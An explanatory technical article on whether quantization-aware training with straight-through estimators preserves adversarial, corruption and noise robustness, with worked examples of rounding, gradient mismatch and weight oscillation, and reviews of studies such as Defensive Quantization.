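# Whether quantization-aware training with straight-through estimators preserves the robustness of full-precision networks

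## Quantization-aware training and the meaning of preserved robustness

A neural network computes with weights, which it learns during training, and activations, the intermediate values it calculates for each input. Developers normally train a network with both stored as 16- or 32-bit floating-point numbers, and this version is called a full-precision network. Quantization replaces those numbers with values from a much smaller set that can be represented in 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), a practical guide from the research arm of the chip maker Qualcomm, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

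Quantization makes almost every number in a network slightly wrong. When the bit-width is low, the usual remedy is quantization-aware training (QAT), which retrains the network while simulating the rounding. QAT often brings accuracy on clean test data back to within a point or so of the original. This doesn't establish whether the retrained network also preserves the original's resistance to tampered, degraded or unfamiliar inputs, and the answer depends a good deal on what "preserves" means.

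### Rounding to a grid

Most methods use uniform quantization, in which the allowed values sit at equal distances from one another. That distance is the step size, s (many papers call it the scale factor). For a signed number stored in b bits, the quantizer is

Q(x) = s · clip( round(x / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1 )

The quantizer divides each value by the step size, rounds the result to the nearest integer, clips that integer to the range that b bits can hold, and multiplies it by the step size. With 4 bits, the integer can take sixteen values, from −8 to 7.

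With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 3.37 after division and 3 after rounding. Clipping leaves the 3 unchanged because it lies inside the range, and multiplying back gives 0.3, an error of 0.037. For a value inside the range, the error is at most half a step, here 0.05. A weight of 0.93 becomes 9.3, then 9, then 7 after clipping, and comes out as 0.7, an error of 0.23. A step size of 0.15 would bring 0.93 back inside the range, but the worst rounding error for all the other weights would rise to 0.075. The choice of step size is therefore a tradeoff between clipping error and rounding error.

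Practical quantizers can add an integer offset, the zero-point, so that the grid need not be centred on zero, which suits activations that are never negative. A layer may have one step size or a separate one for each output channel. The shorthand W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished network with little or no further training, which is usually enough at 8 bits. Nagel and colleagues applied a careful PTQ procedure to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy went from 69.68% in full precision to 69.60% at W8A8 and 68.62% at W4A8. When the same team simply rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4), choosing the ranges to minimise squared error, accuracy fell to 9.62%. QAT from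 that starting point raised it to 68.41%. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, recovered less fully, from 0.71% to 66.29%, compared with 71.72% in full precision. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same pattern for large language models, with PTQ competitive at 8 bits but degrading sharply below 4.

QAT takes more work than PTQ because it needs labelled data, training time and a search for good settings. PTQ keeps the weights close to their trained values, changing them roughly by the rounding error. Because QAT continues training, the weights can move further, and the network can gain or lose properties, including robustness, for reasons unrelated to low precision.

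### One step of quantization-aware training

*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup that most current methods share. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, called the latent weights W, throughout training. One step runs as follows.

1. The program rounds the latent weights to get Ŵ = Q(W). The results lie on the low-precision grid, but the computer still holds them as floating-point numbers, hence the name fake quantization.
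2. It runs the forward pass with the rounded values. A layer that would have computed f(Wx + b) computes f(Ŵx̂ + b) instead, where x̂ = Q(x) is the rounded input to the layer.
3. It compares the output with the correct answer and computes the loss.
4. It propagates the gradient of the loss backwards, and at each quantizer it applies the straight-through estimator (STE), described below.
5. It uses the resulting gradient to update W, not Ŵ, and the next step rounds W afresh.

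The fourth item needs a workaround because Q is a step function, whose derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Ordinary backpropagation would multiply every weight's gradient by zero, and the network would not learn. The STE replaces the derivative of rounding with 1, as if rounding were the identity function, but only in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the rule in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, while studying neurons with all-or-nothing outputs. They credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lectures and acknowledged that the estimate is biased.

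For quantizers the rule usually carries a condition. In the version of Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, the gradient passes only where the value lies inside the clipping range:

∂L/∂W ≈ ∂L/∂Ŵ · 1[ w_min ≤ W ≤ w_max ]

The bracket, an indicator function, equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

The weight of 0.337, for example, rounds to 0.3. Suppose the loss would fall if the rounded weight rose, with a gradient of −0.5 at each step and a learning rate of 0.01. Each update then adds 0.005 to the latent weight, taking it to 0.342, 0.347 and 0.352. The forward pass does not change for the first two steps. At the third, the latent weight crosses 0.35 and the rounded weight jumps to 0.4. QAT keeps latent weights because, if the program stored only the rounded value, the next rounding would erase each addition of 0.005 to 0.3. The weight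 of 0.93, which is outside the range, receives a gradient of zero. It stays at 0.93 unless something else moves it or the range grows, as can happen in methods that also train the step size.

In code the rule takes one line, which Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write as

y = x + stop_gradient(Q(x) − x)

The function stop_gradient returns its argument unchanged in the forward pass and has derivative zero in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the two x terms cancel and y equals Q(x). In the backward pass, only the first x contributes, so this line gives a derivative of 1 everywhere, including outside the clipping range. To get the indicator, the clipping has to happen first, as a separate operation whose gradient is zero outside the range. Lin and colleagues' network already does this, because an activation function that clips values at 0 and 6 comes just before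 the quantizer.

The straight-through estimator computes gradients as if the network's output varied smoothly with its weights, but the real loss changes in jumps. One side effect of this discrepancy, known as gradient mismatch, is that some weights flip back and forth between neighbouring grid values during training. The mismatch also affects robustness tests, because gradient-based attacks on a quantized network have to differentiate through the same quantization function, usually with the same estimator. If the resulting gradients are poor, the network may look more robust than it is, a problem called gradient masking.

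### What a network can be robust against

The most studied kind of robustness is adversarial robustness, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Given an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the network answer wrongly. Much of the work on images applies the limit to each pixel separately, and a common choice is ε = 8 on the colour scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Attacks differ in strength. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient of the loss, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and stays within the limit. Because an attack can fail to find a damaging change that exists, measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on adversarial robustness.

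*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of degradations that no adversary chooses, such as rain, camera noise and bad compression. It contrasts this with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity.

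Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a domain absent from training. The PACS dataset, for instance, contains pictures in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and the usual test trains a model on three of them and measures its accuracy on the fourth. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as corruptions, at most weakly predicts robustness to shifts that arise in real data. Evidence about attacks, corruptions and new domains therefore has to be kept separate, including for quantized networks.

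All these cases involve altered inputs. The quantization literature also uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of the rounding itself. In *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025) seek weights w for which L(q(w)) ≈ L(w), meaning that the loss on ordinary data hardly changes when the weights are rounded. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) use the word in the same sense in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, where they examine why some language models of up to 32 billion parameters degrade more than others under PTQ. So does *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey which states that QAT "significantly improves robustness to quantization". That claim is true but has no bearing on attacks or bad weather. Chen and colleagues use "robustness" mostly to mean that training stays stable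 when its settings change.

A network can tolerate quantization and still become less robust to adversarial attacks. Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, with activations at various bit-widths. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With 5-bit activations, the network's clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.8% in full precision, so it tolerated quantization almost perfectly by the standard of Wenshøj and colleagues. Under a one-step attack with ε = 8, its accuracy was 30.2%, compared with 39.3% for the full-precision network.

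### What it would mean to preserve robustness

The simplest test of preserved robustness is whether the quantized network has the same absolute accuracy as the full-precision one on attacked or corrupted inputs. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of networks that decode brain signals from EEG recordings, reports that the decoder EEGNet had an accuracy under attack of 22.83% in full precision, 22.57% after 8-bit PTQ and 22.52% after 8-bit QAT. By this test both methods preserved robustness, although the full-precision network had little to begin with. Absolute accuracy is probably the measure that matters for deployment, because errors affect users whatever their cause.

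It does mix two things, however. A network that is simply better at the task will usually do better on perturbed inputs too. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of models. One scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, the other 90% and 76%. The second has the higher accuracy under shift, but it lost 14 points getting there and the first lost only 5. Many researchers therefore look at the relative drop. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, a benchmark for quantized networks, compute it for attacks as

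(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

and do likewise for corruptions. By this measure the full-precision network of Lin and colleagues lost 59% of its clean accuracy to the attack and the 5-bit one 68%, so here the relative and absolute readings agree. They need not. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that absolute error on corrupted images fell substantially between AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning in 2012, and the later ResNets, while the decline relative to clean performance did not improve.

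This problem is common with QAT, which can raise or lower clean accuracy. In the experiments of Nagel and colleagues, QAT raised ResNet18's accuracy at W8A8 from 69.68% in full precision to 70.38%, but left MobileNetV2 at W4A4 more than five points below its full-precision accuracy. The relative drop corrects for such differences, but it is also zero for a network so damaged that it gives the same answer to every input, because an attack cannot lower that network's accuracy. It seems safest to report clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the drop together.

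Neither measure identifies the cause of a difference. With PTQ the cause is fairly clear. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded the weights of DeiT-small, an image transformer, to 4 bits using a method that needs no data. Clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.85% to 78.94%, and accuracy at the highest severity of contrast corruption fell from 39.46% to 33.84%. Rounding was the only change to the network, so it caused both drops. After QAT, a network has been both quantized and trained further, so either change could explain a difference. Nagel and colleagues met this ambiguity with clean accuracy. Where their QAT networks beat full precision, they could not tell whether the gain came from the regularising effect of quantization noise or from the additional fine-tuning.

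Extra training alone can change robustness substantially. *Recti-Q* proposes a small trainable correction to the last layer of the quantized network, fitted on 5% of the ordinary ImageNet training images. For ResNet-50 under impulse noise at the highest severity, accuracy was 19.83% in full precision, 19.68% after quantization, and 27.04% after the correction was trained. The quantized file was only slightly smaller than the original (91.02 MB against 97.79 MB), so most of the weights must have stayed in full precision. The gain of seven points therefore came almost entirely from a short period of training on clean images, not from rounding. On DeiT-small the same procedure gained less than half a point on each of the noise corruptions reported, so the effect is hard to predict and has to be measured.

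The way to measure it is a control: take the same full-precision network, give it the same additional training without any quantization, and compare the QAT network with that. Writing R for whichever robustness is at issue,

R(QAT) − R(original) = [R(QAT) − R(retrained)] + [R(retrained) − R(original)]

where "retrained" is the full-precision network after the extra training. The left-hand side is what most papers report. Only the first bracket on the right can count against rounding or the STE.

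Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) ran such a control in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. Their results show how misleading the total change in robust accuracy can be as a measure of quantization's effect. They began with a ResNet20 hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images), which classified 46.43% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255. After W4A4 QAT on clean images, it scored 0.10% under the same attack. The full-precision control, fine-tuned on the same clean images, scored 0.00%. The total change of −46.33 points therefore consists of −46.43 from retraining and +0.10 from quantization. Because both networks had almost no robustness left, the experiment cannot show whether rounding would have damaged a network that was still robust. Li and colleagues trace the contradictory findings of earlier papers to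 such differences in training, particularly whether a study used adversarial training and at what stage.

A fair full-precision control should match the quantized network in starting weights, data, loss and number of epochs. It should also be tuned with equal effort, since a learning rate that suits a 4-bit network may be a poor one for its full-precision counterpart. Even a good control does not separate the effects of rounding from those of the STE, because the full-precision network uses neither. Rounding affects the finished network each time it runs, while the STE affects it only through the weights learned in training. One could tell the two effects apart by running the latent weights without rounding after QAT, or by keeping the rounding and replacing the estimator. The backward rule that Chen and colleagues propose would suit the second experiment because it has an adjustable amplitude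 and becomes exactly the STE when that amplitude is zero.

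## How rounding changes a perturbation inside the network

Rounding activations could make a network more or less robust. It might remove a small perturbation before later layers receive it, but it also turns some small differences into full quantization steps. The outcome depends on how large the perturbation is when it reaches the quantizer and where the activations lie relative to the rounding thresholds.

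### One activation and one rounding step

If a quantizer has a step size of 1 and an activation is 0.40 for the clean image and 0.45 for the perturbed one, both values round to 0 and the perturbation does not reach the next layer. If the values are 0.48 and 0.53 instead, the change is still 0.05, but they round to 0 and 1, so rounding makes the change twenty times larger.

An illustrative calculation gives the average over such cases. Suppose the activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid values, and the perturbation shifts it by d, which is smaller than the step size s. The clean and perturbed values round differently only if a rounding boundary lies between them. Boundaries are s apart, so this happens with probability d/s. The rounded change is then s, and otherwise it is 0:

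mean absolute change = (d/s) · s = d

mean squared change = (d/s) · s² = s · d

Before rounding, the squared change was d². Rounding therefore keeps the average size of the change the same but multiplies its mean square by s/d. With d = 0.05 and s = 1, about 95 activations in 100 stay the same after rounding and the other 5 change by a full step, which raises the mean square from 0.0025 to 0.05. The squares matter because the usual measure of distance between two sets of activations adds them up.

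The same reasoning applies to changes larger than a step. If r is what remains of d after subtracting whole steps, the mean square of the change after rounding is d² + r(s − r). The added term never exceeds s²/4, so rounding hardly affects a change many steps wide.

The average is a poor guide to the effect of an optimised perturbation, because neither of its assumptions holds in a real network. Activations cluster at zero, since the usual activation functions set every negative value to 0, and zero is half a step from the nearest boundary. Rounding therefore erases any change to a zero activation smaller than s/2 and turns a change just above s/2 into s, nearly doubling it. An attacker also chooses the direction of the perturbation so that the changes to many activations add up in the next layer.

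### The error-amplification account

The claim that quantization amplifies attacks goes back to a 2019 paper by Lin and colleagues, which found that rounding the hidden layers made networks more vulnerable. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that reducing the colour depth of the input image, also a form of quantization, weakens some attacks.

To find out why, the team took 128 CIFAR-10 test images, made attacked versions with ε from 1 to 8, and ran both versions through a Wide ResNet. They compared the activations A after the first convolutional layer using a normalised distance, the length of the difference divided by the length of the clean activations:

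D(A, A_adv) = ‖A − A_adv‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Then they rounded both sets of activations to 3 bits and measured the distance again. Rounding reduced the distance when ε was small and increased it when ε was above about 3. Values clustered at zero would produce this kind of threshold. The uniform calculation instead predicts the largest relative growth for the smallest changes.

Lin and colleagues also tracked the distance through VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and found that it grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. Their explanation is that a perturbation of 8 out of 255 is small at the input, where rounding might remove it, but the layers enlarge it until it reaches the range where rounding makes it larger still. Liao and colleagues had already described the growth through the layers in 2018, in work on removing adversarial noise from images. Lin and colleagues added the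 quantizer's role.

The threshold of 3 applies to one layer of one network at 3 bits and should not be treated as a general constant. The distance also doesn't measure direction, which matters because a small disturbance toward a class boundary can change the answer, while a large one that favours no wrong class does little harm. Harm therefore has to be measured by accuracy, which the table gives for the Wide ResNet under a one-step attack at ε = 8. All the networks were trained with the same recipe for 200 epochs, so the full-precision column is a reasonable control. Lin and colleagues rounded only the activations, because an input perturbation travels through them. Later work finds that rounding activations affects robustness more than rounding weights does.

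| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| With penalty (β = 0.001), clean images | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| With penalty (β = 0.001), attacked images | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

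With ordinary training, lowering precision to 4 bits reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on clean images and 20.3 points under attack. VGG-16 did worse than the Wide ResNet, losing about 25 points under attack at 5 bits. The 1-bit and 2-bit results are less informative about attacks because those networks were already failing on clean images.

### Limiting how far a disturbance can grow

The penalty in the lower half of the table acts on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a function f, this is the smallest number k for which

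‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If k is 2, no change to the input can more than double on its way to the output. When layers φ₁ to φ_L follow one another, their constants multiply:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_L)

Twenty-eight layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 each could enlarge a perturbation by a factor of about 165, whereas layers with a constant of 1 could not enlarge it at all. The product of the constants is an upper bound, which a perturbation reaches only if it enters every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most.

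For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any vector. Computing singular values throughout training is too expensive, so Lin and colleagues push each matrix towards orthogonality instead, since an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths. Training minimises

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the layers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They call quantized training with this penalty Defensive Quantization.

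The product bound has a gap, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. With a step of 1, the values 0.499 and 0.501 round to results a full step apart, and moving them closer together on either side of 0.5 does not help. The bound therefore covers the layers between the quantizers but not the quantizers themselves. What does hold is that rounding adds at most one step to the change in each activation, so for n activations

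‖Q(x) − Q(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ + s√n

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the amounts that the quantizers add to a perturbation can at most sum, but with larger constants each layer can multiply what earlier quantizers added. This probably explains why the penalty raised clean accuracy from 42.0% to 95.8% with 1-bit activations.

Rounding weights, unlike rounding activations, cannot turn an arbitrarily small input change into a whole quantization step. If ΔW is the difference between the rounded and original weight matrices, a linear layer with rounded weights turns an input change δ into Wδ + ΔWδ. The extra term shrinks in proportion to δ, though it can still make the layer more sensitive. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) applies the amplification idea to this weight error by measuring the Lipschitz constant of ΔW.

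### How much of the gain comes from rounding

Lin and colleagues present Defensive Quantization as a way to turn rounding into a defence, but most of the robustness gain in their results seems to come from the penalty. At full precision, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding added another 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the number of bits.

At weaker penalties, even this small gain is doubtful. With β = 0.0003, the full-precision network scored 41.8% under attack. The 1-bit network scored 43.2%, and the other four quantized networks scored below the full-precision one. With β = 0.0006, only the 1-bit and 2-bit networks scored above full precision. The paper's summary figure for the gain from quantization uses the best of the five bit-widths in each row, which overstates the benefit of rounding. A fairer reading is that the penalty repaired the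 damage from rounding and, once strong enough, left the quantized networks with a small advantage.

Both gains mostly disappear under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary full-precision network kept 1% accuracy under the multi-step PGD attack at ε = 8, and a network trained with Defensive Quantization, using 1-bit activations and β = 0.002, kept 4%. Defensive Quantization also reports results for images made against a separately trained VGG-16, which do not depend on gradients from the quantized network. Under the multi-step version of that attack, the full-precision network kept 64% accuracy and the quantized network 50%. The paper says that its method consistently improves robustness to such transferred attacks, which is true of its adversarially trained networks but not of this one.

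The method looks better when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 rose from 44% to 50% for a network trained on PGD examples. However, that comparison changes both the penalty and the rounding, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Adding rounding to a trained network without changing its weights isolates the effect of rounding. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Sridhar, Dutta et al., 2022) did this with adversarially trained image classifiers, rounding the activations after a single block. A ResNet18 trained at ε = 8 scored 48.77% under a PGD attack of the same strength. With rounding after the first convolution, it scored 51.00% on images made against the unrounded network, but the gain disappeared, with a score of 48.74%, when the attack used the straight-through estimator to account for the quantizer. Rounding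 after later blocks kept a gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points even under this second attack. Rounding does seem to denoise activations slightly in robust networks, but an attacker who knows about the quantizer can avoid much of the effect.

### Rounding compared with deliberate noise

The rounding errors in QAT might harden a network as noise injection does. The best comparison of the two comes from research on analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as voltage or light and so add random noise to every operation. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise after every layer at test time. They measured the midpoint noise level, the noise standard deviation at which accuracy falls halfway from its peak to chance.

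For ResNet-18, the midpoint was 0.495 in full precision. With 4-bit QAT, it ranged from 0.281 to 0.665, depending on how the program set the step size for activations. It was lowest when each set of activations had its own step size and highest when all of them shared one large, fixed step. An even larger step reduced the network's accuracy to chance. One possible reason for the higher midpoint is that a network trained with a fixed, coarse step learns larger activations, which makes the same noise relatively smaller, but the paper does not establish the cause. VGG-11 also became more tolerant at 4 bits, but it lost more accuracy than ResNet-18. Its midpoint rose from 0.154 to 0.23, while its peak accuracy dropped from 87.7% to 78.3%.

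Training with injected noise raised the midpoint much more, to 3.023 for ResNet-18 and 2.957 for VGG-11. Adding quantization to noisy training brought no significant further gain but did no harm.

That comparison favours noisy training because the team matched the training noise to the test noise at every level, so the figure of 3.023 describes a series of networks rather than one. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports that a network trained at a single noise level lost accuracy when the test noise differed. Over a range of noise levels, this conventional method reached 72.3% of the best achievable score on CIFAR-10, and varying the noise level during training raised that to 97.3%. In the same study, a 4-bit QAT network withstood noise better than an ordinary network but worse than one trained with noise.

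*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison in language models, using simulated weight errors of an analog chip. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Model and training | Without hardware noise (%) | With hardware noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.03 | 62.02 |
| Phi-3-mini, 4-bit QAT | 65.70 | 60.58 |
| Phi-3-mini, trained with noise | 68.44 | 66.22 |
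| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.49 | 35.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 4-bit QAT | 40.24 | 37.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained with noise | 43.22 | 40.91 |

QAT reduced the drop in both models, but it lowered Phi-3-mini's initial accuracy so much that the QAT model was less accurate than the original even with noise. Büchel and colleagues argue that QAT makes a model overfit to "deterministic quantization noise". A given weight always rounds to the same value, so training can compensate for that particular error, whereas random noise is different on every pass. The experiment doesn't test this idea cleanly, because the noise-trained models also had their weights clipped after every update, and the team found in further experiments that clipping contributed more than the noise did.

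Their PTQ results suggest that QAT's tolerance comes from the retraining, not the rounding. One 4-bit version of Phi-3-mini, rounded after training, fell from 67.55% to 43.68% under the same noise, a much larger drop than the original model's, so having weights on a grid evidently gave no protection. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), a study of code-writing models, found instead that quantized models often withstood more weight noise than full-precision ones, and suggests that the gaps between grid values shield them. The PTQ figures are evidence against that as a general rule.

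Rounding error is also not interchangeable with random noise of the same size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with other weight changes of equal magnitude in small chat models, and traced shifts in refusals to the specific rounding error. All the noise in these hardware studies is also random and arises inside the network. An attack perturbs the input in a chosen direction, so a network that tolerates one may not tolerate the other.

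### Error growth in transformers

Lin and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, but most language models are transformers, in which each block adds its output to a running hidden state. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives the corresponding bound, under which each later block can multiply an early error by up to 1 + K, where K is that block's Lipschitz constant. Even if K is 0.1 in every block, an error from the first of 64 blocks could grow about 400-fold.

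Measured errors grow far more slowly. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-block language model, to a 4-bit format without retraining. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points. The study then compared the hidden states of the rounded and original models on the same text, and did the same for a randomly initialised copy. Rounding caused almost the same relative error in the copy's weights, but its final hidden-state error was 5.5 times larger than in the trained model. Small weight errors alone therefore cannot explain why the trained model tolerated rounding so well.

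The explanation lies in how each block's new error combines with the error it inherits. Writing Δh for the error in the hidden state and Δu for the error that block ℓ adds,

‖Δh_ℓ‖² − ‖Δh_(ℓ−1)‖² = ‖Δu_ℓ‖² + 2⟨Δh_(ℓ−1), Δu_ℓ⟩

The last term is negative when the new error points against the old one. In the trained model, it cancelled about half of the newly added error over the first 48 blocks, and in the random model almost none. Removing the opposing component in blocks 17 to 48 nearly tripled the final relative error. Reversing the new error wherever it opposed the old one increased the final error more than eightfold.

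Pretraining can thus produce a network that damps rounding errors, so whether errors grow with depth depends on the particular weights and isn't an inevitable result of stacking layers. This agrees with *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 76 quantized configurations and found that the damage at a given bit-width ranged from slight to severe depending on model size, method and task. But Chen, Beyer and colleagues studied weight errors on ordinary text. An attacker could look for directions that the later blocks fail to cancel, and QAT could strengthen or weaken that cancellation.

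The softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights summing to 1, cannot by itself amplify a perturbation as measured by Euclidean length. Its derivative matrix has entries a_i(1 − a_i) on the diagonal and −a_i·a_j elsewhere, where the a's are the attention weights. The absolute values in row i sum to 2a_i(1 − a_i), which is at most 1/2, so the softmax at least halves any change in the scores. Growth has to come from the steps around it, such as the products of activations that form the scores. Some accounts nevertheless place the amplification in the softmax itself. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the bottleneck for quantization and warns of exponential amplification there.

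Jumps like those in the 0.40 and 0.48 example also occur in real transformers. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the input of Llama-3.1-8B in minute increments and recorded the final hidden state. The median rate of change was exactly zero, while the mean was in the millions, because most increments vanished in rounding and a few caused sudden jumps. Values were rounded to 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the jumps were tiny in absolute terms. With much larger perturbations, the response depended on the direction of the input change and rounding hardly mattered. In a coarser 16-bit format, the transitions between these regimes came at larger perturbations. A 4-bit grid might push them far enough to affect real attacks, but the study did not test precision that low.

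Rounding to 8 bits seems too fine to erase much of the difference between two inputs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded stored hidden states from full-precision transformers and found that 8-bit rounding never made the states of two different prompts identical, while 4-bit rounding clearly reduced the distances between them.

Tests on altered text have not shown the harm expected from amplification. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of everyday alteration, such as typos, slang and emoji, to questions for LLaMA-3-8B. Five 4-bit versions handled them about as well as the original. However, a typo can replace whole tokens, the chunks of text a model reads, which is a large change to the input rather than a small push towards a boundary. The survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026)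 nevertheless extends the amplification account to deliberate attacks on language models, claiming that the perturbation and the rounding error reinforce each other at every layer. The cancellation in Qwen3-32B shows that errors need not combine in that way. To settle this for QAT, researchers would have to send the same attack through a retrained transformer with rounding switched on and then off, and record the normalised distance at every layer.

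## What the straight-through estimator does to the weights

The straight-through estimator can affect a finished network's robustness only through the weights that training produces. Its best-known side effect is that some weights keep crossing back and forth over a rounding threshold until training stops. Researchers disagree about whether this crossing damages the network or is the reason quantization-aware training works.

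### Gradient mismatch in a one-weight model

Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the STE updates the latent weight using the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded weight. The rounded weight then either stays where it is or jumps by a full quantization step, so its change does not match the size of the update.

Wenshøj and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a model that has a single weight, f(x) = q(w)·x, an input of x = 1 and a target of 0.75. If the step size is 1, the rounded weight near the target can only be 0 or 1, and the threshold between them is at 0.5. The loss is ½(q(w) − 0.75)², and the STE gradient is

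q(w) − 0.75

The gradient is −0.75 below the threshold and +0.25 above it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latent weight rises by 0.075 at each step below the threshold and falls by 0.025 at each step above it. If the weight starts at 0.41, it changes as follows.

| Step | Latent weight | Rounded weight | STE gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.281 |
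| 3 | 0.560 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.281 |

From step 2, the pattern repeats every four steps. The rounded weight is 1 in three of every four steps, so its average is exactly the target of 0.75. Based on the gradient, the loss should fall by about 0.006 between steps 5 and 6, but it rises by 0.25.

PTQ would do better here. Ordinary training would bring the weight to 0.75, and rounding it to 1 would give a constant squared error of 0.0625. Under the STE, the squared error averages 0.1875, three times as much.

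Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, analysed the same kind of model and derived how often the weight oscillates. If w* is the best full-precision value, the frequency is

f = |q(w*) − w*| / s

In the example this frequency is 0.25, or one cycle every four steps. The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so the usual practice of lowering it towards the end of training makes the swings smaller but does not stop them or make them less frequent.

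Many papers call the STE a biased estimator and treat the bias as its basic flaw. Nagel and colleagues object that the term has a clear meaning only for units that switch on at random, the setting in which Bengio and colleagues used it. In ordinary QAT the latent weights never enter the forward pass, so they have no correct gradient against which to measure the STE's bias. Instead, they accumulate small updates until the total is large enough to change a rounded weight.

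This objection seems right for weights but weaker for activations. The gradient for an early layer passes back through every later activation quantizer, so the STE changes that gradient as well as how the weights respond to it. This difference helps explain why the choice of estimator matters much more for activations than for weights.

### The push towards rounding thresholds

Wenshøj and colleagues explain the oscillation by splitting the quantized loss into the full-precision loss and the difference that rounding makes:

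L(q(w)) = L(w) + [ L(q(w)) − L(w) ]

For the squared loss, the bracket expands to

½x²(q(w)² − w²) + xy(w − q(w))

Now differentiate with respect to w and, following the STE, set the derivative of q to 1. The part containing y disappears, because w and q(w) then have the same derivative. The rest leaves

STE gradient = x(wx − y) + x²(q(w) − w)

The first term is the ordinary full-precision gradient, which pulls the weight towards 0.75 in the example. The second depends only on the rounding error. Because gradient descent subtracts the gradient, this term moves the weight away from the grid value it rounds to. It pushes a weight of 0.3, which rounds to 0, up towards the threshold at 0.5, and a weight of 0.7, which rounds to 1, down towards the same threshold. The push is zero when the weight is exactly on a grid value, but any deviation from it brings the push back.

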